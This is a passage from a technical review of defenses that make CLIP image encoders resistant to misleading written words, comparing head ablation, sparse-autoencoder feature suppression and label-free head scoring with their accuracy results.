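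An attention head writes to every token, but Dyslexify sets only its contribution to the class token to zero. Let $c_{\ell-1}$ be the class token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $o_{i,\ell}$ what head $i$ of that layer would add to it. With a circuit $C$ switched off, the class token after the attention step is

$$c'_\ell=c_{\ell-1}+\sum_{(i,\ell)\notin C}o_{i,\ell}$$

The intervention does not change what these heads write to the patch tokens. This keeps it small, but the patch tokens still contain information about the text. A head outside the circuit can copy that information into the class token in a later layer, which is one reason switching off a single head is unlikely to be enough. For the same reason, the defense does not protect larger systems that use the encoder's patch tokens, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge.

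To apply this defense, the program has to intercept the head's update to the class token, which adds almost no computing time. Deleting the head's output weights instead would switch the head off for every token, not just the class token, because all tokens share those weights.

### A head that detects text

A head's attention weights have to add up to one, even when the picture contains nothing the head responds to. Researchers have found that transformers often direct the spare attention to one token, known as an attention sink. The heads in Dyslexify's circuits seem to use the class token this way. They mostly attend to it when a picture has no text, and shift attention to the patches when text is present.

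Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6 (counting from zero). For each image, they added up the head's attention to all patches. This total was generally higher on ImageNet-100-typo than on the original photographs. Used to detect pasted words, the total had a ROC-AUC of 0.887 (guessing would give 0.5). This means that a randomly chosen image with a pasted word had a higher total than a randomly chosen original 88.7% of the time.

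The figure probably understates how well the head detects text. The totals for the original photographs formed two clusters, and the group found incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright tags, in images from the higher cluster, which the test had counted as text-free. A linear classifier trained for the same task scored a perfect 1.0, but it had learned what the pasted words looked like and labeled many photographs with real writing as text-free.

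This result also removes some of the ambiguity in the Typographic Attention Score. ImageNet-100-typo places words at random positions, so a bias toward the bottom of the image couldn't explain why this head responds to them. But the check covers only one head, and some other heads in the circuits could still have a positional bias.

The attention sink helps explain why switching off these heads does so little damage on clean images. When an image contains no text, most of the heads copy little from it. They still copy something from the class token, so setting their output to zero removes that too.

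### Turning the heads up and down

A high score shows only that a head attends to text. To test whether the circuit causes typographic attacks to succeed, Hufe and colleagues left the heads on and changed how they divide their attention. A coefficient α sets the share that the class token gives to itself, and the patches get the rest in their original proportions:

$$a'_{\text{cls}}=\alpha,\qquad a'_t=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}$$

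The sum is again over the patches. In the example head, the attention weights are 0.6 on the class token, 0.3 on the word and 0.1 on the rest of the picture.

| α | Class token | Patches with the word | Other patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 (unchanged) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The group tried eleven values of α from 0 to 1 on ImageNet-100-typo and tracked the probabilities of the two competing labels. Raising α made the attacks less effective: the probability of the written word fell and that of the true object rose. Lowering α made the attacks more effective. (A figure caption in the paper states the direction the wrong way round, but the equation and the written results agree.)

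This is better evidence than the scores, because the same heads can strengthen or weaken the attack while the picture and the rest of the network stay the same. The test doesn't isolate text completely, since a high α also cuts off whatever these heads copy from the object's patches. But the probability of the true object went up, so on attacked images that loss mattered less than removing the word.

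A head with α set to 1 still copies information from the class token, so it is not switched off. Liu and colleagues later used this setting in their own defense for classification because it disturbs the model's internal state less than switching the head off does.

Hufe and colleagues warn that an attacker could also use knowledge of the text-reading heads. An image designed to draw more of these heads' attention to its patches should make a written word even more effective against an undefended model.

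### How much accuracy comes back

In the published version, the circuits contain 8 to 29 heads. The table shows accuracy before and after switching them off, first on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs and then on the version with pasted words.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Clean ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 74.36% → 75.00% | 46.94% → 66.84% |
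| ViT-L | 29 of 288 (10.1%) | 79.76% → 79.52% | 51.90% → 72.22% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 (6.2%) | 83.74% → 83.40% | 54.08% → 75.34% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 83.24% → 82.58% | 46.70% → 68.76% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 (4.5%) | 85.06% → 84.72% | 61.90% → 78.64% |

The gains on images with pasted words range from 16.7 points for bigG to 22.1 for ViT-G. Although ViT-G gained the most points, it recovered the smallest share of its loss. Pasted words had lowered its score by 36.5 points, the most of any encoder, and the defense recovered 60% of that, compared with 72 or 73% for the other four. The remaining loss may come from text that still reaches the class token by other routes and from letters that cover part of the object.

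The heads that Hufe and colleagues found using printed words also matter for handwriting. For the three sets of photographs with real notes, the next table compares the scores from the published version of the paper, which Liu and colleagues reprint, with the undefended scores from the first version.

| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 59.2% → 68.3% | 55.6% → 85.0% | 59.1% → 72.7% |
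| ViT-L | 55.5% → 71.0% | 51.1% → 60.6% | 60.0% → 76.4% |
| ViT-H | 55.8% → 68.3% | 46.1% → 72.2% | 50.9% → 70.9% |
| ViT-G | 52.3% → 62.0% | 51.7% → 67.2% | 55.5% → 71.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.1% → 72.9% | 48.3% → 68.3% | 50.0% → 69.1% |

Accuracy rose in all fifteen cases, by an average of about 12 points on RTA-100, 20 on Disentangling and 17 on PAINT. Encoder size made no consistent difference. The gains varied most on Disentangling, from 9 points for ViT-L to 29 for ViT-B, and the small number of photographs can explain only part of that spread.

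### More heads are not always better

The two versions of the paper used different circuits for the same five encoders, so comparing their gains gives a rough idea of how much the choice of heads matters. The gains below are in percentage points on ImageNet-100-typo.

| Encoder | Heads, first version | Gain | Heads, published version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 6 | 19.6 | 8 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 13 | 13.1 | 29 | 20.3 |
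| ViT-H | 30 | 18.8 | 24 | 21.3 |
| ViT-G | 27 | 17.3 | 29 | 22.1 |
| ViT-bigG | 59 | 15.5 | 26 | 16.7 |

ViT-L shows the intended effect of the skip rule. Its circuit more than doubled in length, and its gain on RTA-100 rose from 6.1 to 15.5 points. On Disentangling, however, the longer circuit did worse than the shorter one, at 60.6% against 65.0%, a difference of eight photographs.

In bigG, the published version switches off fewer than half as many heads as the first version and gains slightly more. Many of the original 59 heads, like head D in the example, probably didn't need to be switched off. The skip rule can't explain the shorter list, because with the same ranking and clean images, a search with skips accepts every head that a search without them accepts, and possibly more. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the ranking or the sample of clean images.

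### Losses on clean images

On clean ImageNet-100 photographs, four of the five encoders lost between 0.2 and 0.7 points of accuracy, and ViT-B gained 0.6. A gain is possible because some ordinary photographs contain watermarks or other lettering that can mislead the model, though 0.6 points is only about 32 images out of 5,000.

ImageNet-100 is a favorable test, since the selection program used images of the same classes to decide when to stop. In their abstract, Hufe and colleagues claim a loss of less than 1% for this dataset only, so they also tested the encoders on Aircraft (100 types of airplane) and Food-101 (101 dishes). In the first version, the changes on these two datasets were mostly within a point in either direction. On Food-101, ViT-H lost 0.42 points and ViT-G lost 0.36.

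ViT-L is the exception in the published version. With 13 heads switched off, it had gained a fraction of a point on both Aircraft and Food-101, but with 29 it lost more on both than the general pattern would suggest. ViT-L also has the largest circuit relative to its size. The one-point tolerance applies only to ImageNet accuracy, and heads that contribute little there may still help to tell one airplane or dish from another. The fixed projection had the same weakness on a much larger scale. A user with specialized images could reduce the risk by running the selection on a sample of their own clean, labeled images, which is all the program needs.

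The ability to read falls much further, by 8 to 30 points, which is the intended effect.

### A model for skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions, to study an application where written words do more harm than good. They printed misleading labels on images from four datasets and selected a circuit with the usual tolerance and skip limit. ISIC2019 has two classes here, benign and malignant, while HAM10k has seven diagnoses and BCN20k has eight.

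| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80% | 77.47% | 55.19% | 70.92% | 70% |
| Melanoma | 84.10% | 84.40% | 62.10% | 81.40% | 88% |
| BCN20k | 31.99% | 32.49% | 19.65% | 26.46% | 55% |
| HAM10k | 35.66% | 40.20% | 19.48% | 24.42% | 31% |

Printed words lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points. On ISIC2019, accuracy fell to 55%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Switching off the text-reading heads recovered most of the loss on ISIC2019 and nearly all of it on the Melanoma dataset, and it barely changed accuracy on clean images.

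The HAM10k result is harder to interpret because the defense raised accuracy by 4.5 points on clean images, almost as much as the 4.9 points on attacked ones. Most of the gain may therefore be unrelated to text. For example, switching off the heads could have shifted the model's predictions toward diagnoses that are common in this dataset. On BCN20k, accuracy rose by only half a point on clean images and by 6.8 points on attacked ones, so there the defense more clearly reduced the effect of the words.

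All of these attacks were synthetic and used the same three fonts as ImageNet-100-typo. The results show that a medical model built on CLIP inherits the weakness and that Dyslexify can reduce it. The defended model is still far from usable for diagnosis on the two datasets with many categories, where it is wrong more than half the time even without an attack.

Hufe and colleagues also trained word probes on WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for chest X-rays, and these identified the pasted words more accurately than the probes on the lesion model did. They suggest this is because the X-rays used in training often carry printed markers such as an "R". A defender would have to be more careful with such a model, because switching off the text-reading heads could remove useful information, such as which side of the body a marker indicates, along with the attacker's words.

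### Runtime and memory

Dyslexify only runs images through the encoder, once to score the heads and then again for each head it tries. Using the whole ImageNet-100 training set on one H200 card, it took about 1.1 hours for ViT-B, 6.5 for ViT-L and 6.7 for ViT-H. Learning a prefix takes much longer for ViT-B and ViT-H, and about as long for ViT-L. ViT-L probably took almost as long as the larger ViT-H because its circuit contains many heads, and each additional head requires another pass over the images.

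These times are for far more data than the method needs. Hufe and colleagues report that a random 5% sample gives nearly the same circuits and similar gains. If the time falls in proportion to the number of images, that sample would take about three minutes for ViT-B and 20 minutes for each of the other two. All five encoders, including those with more than a billion parameters, fit on a single Titan RTX with 24 gigabytes of memory.

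The images used to score the heads may matter more. Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify with attention scores computed from 0.1% of ImageNet's training set, about 1,280 images. On the Disentangling photographs, ViT-B stayed within about one percentage point of its published score. ViT-H fell from 72.2% to 53.9% and bigG from 68.3% to 55.6%, while ViT-L and ViT-G each rose by about 8 points. The ranking of heads in the larger encoders is evidently sensitive to the images used, so anyone who builds a circuit for one of these encoders should test it on attacked images before using it.

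## Can individual text features be suppressed instead of whole heads?

Suppressing about 1% of the features in a learned dictionary makes CLIP's ViT-B/32 roughly as resistant to written words as Defense-Prefix does, and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. When an attention head carries both text and other information the model needs, Dyslexify can only keep or remove both. Editing single features could, in principle, remove only the text.

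### A dictionary for internal vectors

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger one. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

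ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation. Training minimizes

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on codes that use many features. Top-k autoencoders instead keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. Training requires no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, usually by looking at the images that activate it most.

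In an invented example, a dictionary has three features for vectors with two coordinates. The vector for an apple with a note on it is (1.4, 0.8).

| Feature | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Lettering | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Gadget | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (1.4, 0.8) |

Activations of 2.6, 2 and 0.8 would produce the same vector, but they add up to 5.4 instead of 3, so the sparsity term favors the code in the table. Setting the lettering activation to zero leaves (2, 0), which is the fruit alone. Zeroing the second coordinate instead would also erase every gadget.

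A real dictionary never reconstructs its input exactly, so replacing $x$ with the edited reconstruction loses any part of $x$ that the dictionary didn't reconstruct. Subtracting only the suppressed features' contributions from the original $x$ avoids that loss.

### How far can one feature move the output?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder expands a token's 768 numbers into 49,152 features. The class token activated few features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7 (counting from zero), which is roughly where Hufe and colleagues began to detect written words in that token using probes.

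To measure how well a feature controls the model, the group took a vocabulary of 5,000 words and computed CLIP's probability for each word on a set of images. They then set the feature's activation to a high value at every token and computed the probabilities again. With $P_i(w)$ and $\tilde P_i(w)$ for the probability of word $w$ on image $i$ before and after, the steerability of feature $f$ is in effect

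$$S_f=\sum_{w}\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\big(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\big)^2$$

A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over four words scores about 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The group counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over about ten words. In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features passed. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features passed (11%), and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One of these always produced "dragon".

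Single neurons were steerable about as often as features, but the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so features gave access to more of the vocabulary. In samples of a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features, the neurons gave access to about 50 words and the features to about 550.

Steerability is only indirectly relevant to typographic attacks, because it measures the effect of turning a feature up as far as it will go, while a defense turns features off.

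### Choosing 495 text features

For the defense, Joseph and colleagues used only the last layer. They pasted text on every ImageNet-100 photograph and compared each feature's average activation on the attacked and original images. A feature counted as typographic if its average rose by more than a threshold τ:

$$F=\{\,j:\ \text{mean}_{\text{attacked}}(z_j)>\text{mean}_{\text{clean}}(z_j)+\tau\,\}$$

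This rule favors features that respond to lettering in general. If the attacks use 100 words equally often, a feature that fires only for "tiger", at strength 20, raises its average by just 0.2, well below the final threshold of 1. The second step may add some of these word-specific features, because it includes any feature whose direction has a cosine above 0.2 with one already on the list. This standard is loose, allowing an angle of up to 78 degrees. The final list had 495 features, and the defense sets their activations to zero.

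By the last layer, other parts of the encoder have already copied the text into the class token, so this defense is more like Materzyńska and colleagues' projection than like switching off heads. Unlike the projection, it leaves an image's encoding unchanged if the suppressed features were already inactive, which probably explains much of why it loses less clean accuracy.

The table gives object accuracy on photographs of real notes.

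| Defense | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, but it beats the prefix on PAINT by about one photograph out of 110. Its gains over the undefended model are more convincing, at roughly 60 photographs on RTA-100 and 45 on Disentangling. The two defenses are easy to combine because the prefix changes the labels and the paper's method changes the image embedding. Compared with the prefix alone, the combination gained about nine photographs on Disentangling and none on the other two sets. The paper reports neither text confusion rates nor reading accuracy for these tests.

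Liu and colleagues also judge the method comparable to Defense-Prefix. They suggest that steering with SAE features cannot do much better than that unless researchers first trace which parts of the encoder cause the errors. Results from one encoder and one layer are weak evidence for such a limit. Liu and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison, citing code availability, although Joseph and colleagues announced the release of their code and trained autoencoders.

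Suppressing features in a different layer might work better, since the best results on two tasks with other misleading cues came from earlier in the network. Suppressing features for blond hair in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy at recognizing gender in the worst-performing group of celebrity photographs from 77.8% to 81.1%. On the waterbird photographs, suppressing background features worked best in layer 2, but raised accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Accuracy reached 36.6%, in layer 5, when the researchers accepted losses of up to four points elsewhere. In a separate test on ViT-B/32, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also found that a standard SAE modestly raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land, from 48% to 53%.

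### Which features change the answer?

An active feature does not necessarily affect the label. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimated how much each feature contributes to the match between an image and a prompt. They trained top-k autoencoders with 30,000 features on the final class token of four sizes of CLIP encoder. If $y$ is the cosine between image and prompt and $a_j$ the activation of feature $j$, the feature's attribution is

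$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The left-hand difference is the change in the match when the feature is turned off. Computing it exactly would take a separate run for every feature, while the approximation on the right needs only one gradient. Zeroing the features with the highest attributions lowered the match much faster than zeroing random active features. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, some of the most active features contributed nothing to the match with the correct label or even reduced it. Selecting features by activation alone, as was done for the 495 features, may therefore include some that don't contribute to the attack.

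Dreyer and colleagues used the attributions to look for mistakes in ViT-B/16 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each class, they recorded how much each feature normally contributes on images of that class. They took images from other classes that the model matched strongly to the label, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. Manual review left 232 failure cases. Most involved ambiguous words such as "crane" (76) or compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" (78). Another 57 came from misleading visual associations, and 21 from text in the image.

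So written words mislead CLIP even without an attack, though they account for only 9% of the failures found. The dictionaries also show that ViT-L/14 has separate features that respond to captions, to watermarks, and to the letter O or the digit 0.

Longer prompts helped in the text cases. Dreyer and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how reliably CLIP ranked true examples of a class above the misleading images. Averaging over sentence templates such as "an image of a ..." raised the ROC-AUC by 0.06, and adding a fuller class description as well raised it by 0.12, with a standard error of 0.03 in each case. They suggest that extra characters in the prompt dilute the match with a short written word. That could also explain why Azuma and Matsui's prefix helped a little on real notes even when they trained it without attacked images.

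The group did not suppress text features as a defense, but a case study on skin lesions suggests another way to use a dictionary. A classifier trained on WhyLesionCLIP's embeddings treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. The group used an SAE feature to find the direction of redness in the embedding, then retrained the classifier on embeddings shifted by random amounts along it. After retraining, adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5 points, compared with 21 before. The same procedure might teach a classifier to ignore lettering without deleting anything from the embedding. It would work for classifiers that have no text prompt, where a prefix is useless.

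### What a dictionary costs

Better reconstruction requires more active features, which makes each image's code harder to interpret and edit. In one of Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders, trained on the MLP output of layer 5, an average of 368 active features per token captured 77% of the variation, while capturing 98% took 1,840. Their top-k version for the last layer captured 78% with 64 active features. Some information about text may lie in the missing 22%, and suppressing features can't remove it.

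Features can also mix things that a defender would like to keep apart. Most of the features that Dreyer and colleagues found in ViT-L/14 activated on sets of images with little visual resemblance. Text features should do this to some extent, since a watermark can appear on anything, but it makes the list hard to check by eye. When Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on all the heads of a layer at once, the features mixed contributions from many heads. The head that contributed most to a feature typically supplied only 10 to 14% of it, compared with the 6 to 8% expected by chance. A defender can't use such a feature to identify which head reads text, so Liu and colleagues train a separate dictionary for each head.

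Training took Dreyer and colleagues about 3 hours for ViT-B/32, 6 for ViT-B/16 and 12 to 16 for the larger encoders, on one or more data-center cards. Dyslexify finds heads in less time, though on different hardware, and the training has to be repeated for each encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) applied a dictionary for the original CLIP to a fine-tuned version. The unexplained share of the variation rose from 22% to 128%, which is worse than using no dictionary, and only 19% of the original features survived. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, as PAINT does, still left 65% unexplained. Suppressing features in a patched encoder would therefore require a new dictionary.

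*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to produce sparse features, so it needs no separate dictionary. The paper shows how to suppress features for objects, not for text, and applying the method to existing encoders would require retraining them.

### Removing text directions without a dictionary

Joseph and colleagues needed attacked and clean versions of the same photographs to choose their features. A defender with such pairs can also compute a text direction directly. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this inside an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They first looked for the connections between heads and MLPs that an attack depends on. To test a connection, they replaced the signal it carried for the attacked photograph with the signal for the clean one, and dropped the connection from the circuit if the written word's score hardly changed.

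For each component in the remaining circuit, the average difference between its normalized outputs with and without text gives a direction $v$. When the model runs, the defense changes the component's output $h$ at each token to

$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v$$

Like suppressing an SAE feature, this changes nothing when the output has no component along the text direction. The strength α is adjustable. The table shows ImageNet results for three kinds of printed text, at settings that cut attack success by more than 90%.

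| Text | Text confusion rate | Object accuracy, attacked | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| In a border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The edit almost eliminates the attack but recovers only 47 to 69% of the object accuracy lost to the text. With large text, the share of images classified as neither the object nor the written word rises from about 26% to 47%, if both rates cover the same images. The letters may hide some of those objects, and the edit may have damaged the representation of others. The 7-point loss on clean images in the border test suggests that the directions found there encode more than text.

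Żukowska and colleagues built their circuits for 13 words they knew to be effective attacks and averaged the results over those attacks, but an attacker can use other words. The search is also slow because it has to test every connection at least once, and the group has not yet extended it to the largest encoders.

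## Can text-reading heads be found without labels and silenced only when text appears?

A defender can find text-reading heads without class labels. Silencing them only when their output is unusually strong reduces clean accuracy less than silencing them on every image, but setting the thresholds still requires some labeled attack images. Dyslexify relies on labels because it measures accuracy again each time it switches off another head. In 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced that search with scores computed once for each late head, using random directions in a July paper and learned dictionaries in a November one. Both methods silence the selected heads by moving all of the class token's attention onto itself, a setting that Hufe and colleagues had used to test their circuits.

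### Random directions as candidate concepts

For each token $t$ in an image, an attention head extracts a vector $v_t$, which has 64 dimensions in ViT-B, and gives it a weight $a_t$. If the head carries information about lettering, some direction in this vector space should correspond to it, but nobody knows in advance which one. The July method draws candidate directions at random, whereas a sparse autoencoder would learn them from data. It draws 16 for each dimension, or 1,024 per head in ViT-B.

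Let $r$ be one of these directions and $q_t=v_t\cdot r$ the value of token $t$ along it. The value of the head's output along $r$ is the weighted average

$$F=\sum_t a_t q_t$$

The weights come from raw attention scores $b_t$, through the same exponential formula that turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities. Liu and colleagues measure a token's contribution by how fast $F$ rises when $b_t$ rises. Because the weights add up to one, raising one token's raw score takes weight away from all the others:

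$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_t}=a_t(1-a_t)\,q_t-\sum_{k\neq t}a_t a_k q_k=a_t\,(q_t-F)$$

A token's attribution is its attention weight times the amount by which its value exceeds the weighted average. It is positive when more attention to that token would push the output further along $r$.

To turn attributions into a score for text, the group pastes a word onto each image, so the program knows which patches contain it. Let $A_{\text{text}}$ be the average attribution of those patches, counting negative values as zero, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ the same average for the other patches. The normalized Text Attribution Score is

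$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{text}}+A_{\text{rest}}}$$

In an invented example with one head, two random directions, and a picture of a dog with a word on it, the weighted average $F$ is 1 in both cases.

| Token | Attention weight | Value along A | Attribution for A | Value along B | Attribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Word patch | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
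| Dog patch | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Grass patch | 0.1 | −3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Along direction A, the text average is 0.6 and the average for the other two patches is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, so the score is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. Along direction B, the word's attribution is negative and the score is zero. Dyslexify's attention score for this image would be 0.5 regardless of what the head copied, because it depends only on the attention weights.

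A head's final score is the average over all directions and images. The pasted words have random fonts and colors and appear equally often at each of the four borders. A head that merely favors the bottom of every picture therefore gains no advantage, although it could in Dyslexify's ranking.

### Why random search is feasible inside one head

Most random directions have little to do with lettering. Suppose that a patch's vector is $v=\alpha c+\xi$, where $c$ is the direction for lettering, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\xi$ is everything else that the head extracted there. Along a random direction, the patch has the value

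$$v\cdot r=\alpha\,(c\cdot r)+\xi\cdot r$$

The first term is the signal and the second is interference. Both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, so most of the benefit of a small space comes from reduced interference. A single head's vectors have less interference because they exclude the content extracted by other heads, which is mixed together in a full token.

Liu and colleagues estimate how often a random direction separates the lettering from the interference. With $N$ tokens, it does so when a number $Z$ drawn from the standard normal distribution satisfies

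$$Z>\frac{\lVert\xi\rVert_{\max}\sqrt{4\log N}+\tau\sqrt d}{\alpha}$$

Here $\lVert\xi\rVert_{\max}$ is the length of the largest interference vector, and $\tau$ is a safety margin. For ViT-B/16, which has 197 tokens, $Z$ must exceed 2.3 if the interference is half as large as the signal and the margin is zero. About 1.1% of random directions meet this condition, so about 430 directions give a 99% chance of at least one success, and the method draws 1,024. If the vector instead combined unrelated interference of that size from twelve heads, the interference would be √12 times longer, $Z$ would have to exceed 8, and about one direction in a quadrillion would succeed.

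This argument is about finding at least one good direction, but a head's score averages over good and bad directions alike. There is a simpler explanation for why the average works. Write $o$ for the weighted average of the head's vectors. Then $q_t-F$ is $(v_t-o)\cdot r$, and over many random directions its positive part averages out to a number proportional to the length of $v_t-o$. A patch's average attribution is therefore proportional to

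$$a_t\,\lVert v_t-o\rVert$$

This quantity is large when the head attends to a patch and extracts something there that differs from its overall output, and it doesn't depend on any concept direction. The published score takes the ratio for each direction before averaging, so it matches this quantity only approximately, but the match would explain why the random draw hardly matters. When the group repeated the experiment with four random seeds, ViT-B/16's accuracy on the attack datasets varied by no more than a tenth of a point. The largest standard deviation for any encoder was 3.7 points, or about four photographs, for bigG on PAINT.

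Some individual directions seem meaningful. The attribution maps for high-scoring directions concentrated on lettering, while the map for a poorly aligned direction was diffuse, with no clear subject.

### Under a minute, with 1,280 images

The July method needs 1,280 unlabeled ImageNet photographs, about 0.1% of the training set, and searches only the last fifth of the layers. Finding the heads on one A100 took from 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16 to 45.7 seconds for bigG. Dyslexify's search over the full ImageNet-100 training set took hours.

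The program selects heads whose score is more than $z$ standard deviations above their layer's average, with a default of $z$ = 1. Liu and colleagues tried three values of $z$ on ViT-H/14, which has 96 heads in its last six layers.

| Threshold $z$ | Heads selected | Object accuracy, RTA-100 | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 83.3% |
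| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 83.2% |

The four highest-scoring heads account for more than half of the gain. Lowering the threshold from $z$ = 1 to $z$ = 0.5 added nine heads but barely changed either accuracy.

A threshold set relative to each layer will usually select a head or two in every layer, including layers where no head reads text. This could matter in ViT-H/14, where few heads between layers 22 and 26 score as text-focused. The text-focused heads in ViT-B/16 are spread more evenly across layers.

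Object accuracy rose for all five encoders on all four attack datasets. The gains ranged from 7.7 points for ViT-L/14 on PAINT to 36.1 points for ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 on Disentangling. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The method scores heads without class labels, but the group sometimes chose $z$ with a small calibration set instead of using the default.

### One dictionary per head

In November, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a later vector instead of reconstructing its own input. Let $x_i$ be the output of head $i$ before multiplication by $W^O$. In a layer with $h$ heads, the transcoder computes

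$$z=\text{Top-128}\big([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h]+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training on ImageNet photographs, without their labels, brings $\hat y$ close to what the whole attention block adds to the token. Each head has its own encoder matrix $W_i$, so every feature in $z$ depends on exactly one head. Across all heads in a layer, at most 128 features can be active at once, and a shared decoder combines them.

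In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had made the opposite choice for language models, training one dictionary on all the heads of a layer together so that it could capture features spread across several heads. They then split each feature's direction into one piece per head and used the lengths of the pieces to estimate which head was responsible. They also estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, have several unrelated roles. If CLIP's heads are similar, an encoder for each head can identify which head a feature comes from, but silencing that head may still remove other features.

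### Text features activate on unrelated pictures

The dictionaries allow a second way to find text-reading heads, which requires no pasted words. For each feature, take the $n$ images that activate it most strongly and let $e_i$ be the CLIP embedding of image $i$. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{CS}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced the measure to estimate how easily a person could recognize the common theme in a component's example images. Liu and colleagues found another use for it. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats have embeddings that lie close together. A lettering feature activates on product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common apart from the writing, so their average similarity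 is low.

In layer 10 of ViT-B/16, two text features had Clarity Scores of 0.23 and 0.27, while two object features scored 0.70 and 0.72. The researchers chose these four as clear examples of each type, and many features score in between. A head's score is the average of its features' scores. The defense selects heads that score more than one standard deviation below their layer's average, which requires no labels or validation set.

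Text attribution and clarity are quite different measurements but tend to identify the same heads. In all 29 late layers examined across the five encoders, heads with higher text attribution tended to have lower clarity. Each layer has only 16 heads, so the correlation in any single layer is imprecise, and layers of the same encoder are not independent evidence.

Clarity scoring also works with fairly few images. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation between a head's score and its actual importance, meaning the object accuracy recovered by silencing that head alone, was 0.55 with 1,000 images and 0.71 with 50,000. On ViT-H/14, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.40. With 50,000 images, clarity identified 83% of the most important quarter of heads on ViT-B/16 and 46% on ViT-H/14. The defense still gained more on ViT-H/14, perhaps because testing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of redundant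 heads.

### Silencing a head only when its output is strong

A fixed defense silences the selected heads on every image, including those without text. The November paper adds a gate that decides separately for each head and image. It measures the length of what the head would add to the class token:

$$\varphi(x)=\Big\lVert\Big(\sum_t a_t v_t\Big)W^O\Big\rVert$$

Beforehand, the defender computes the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this length on clean images. When the model runs, the program silences the head only if

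$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

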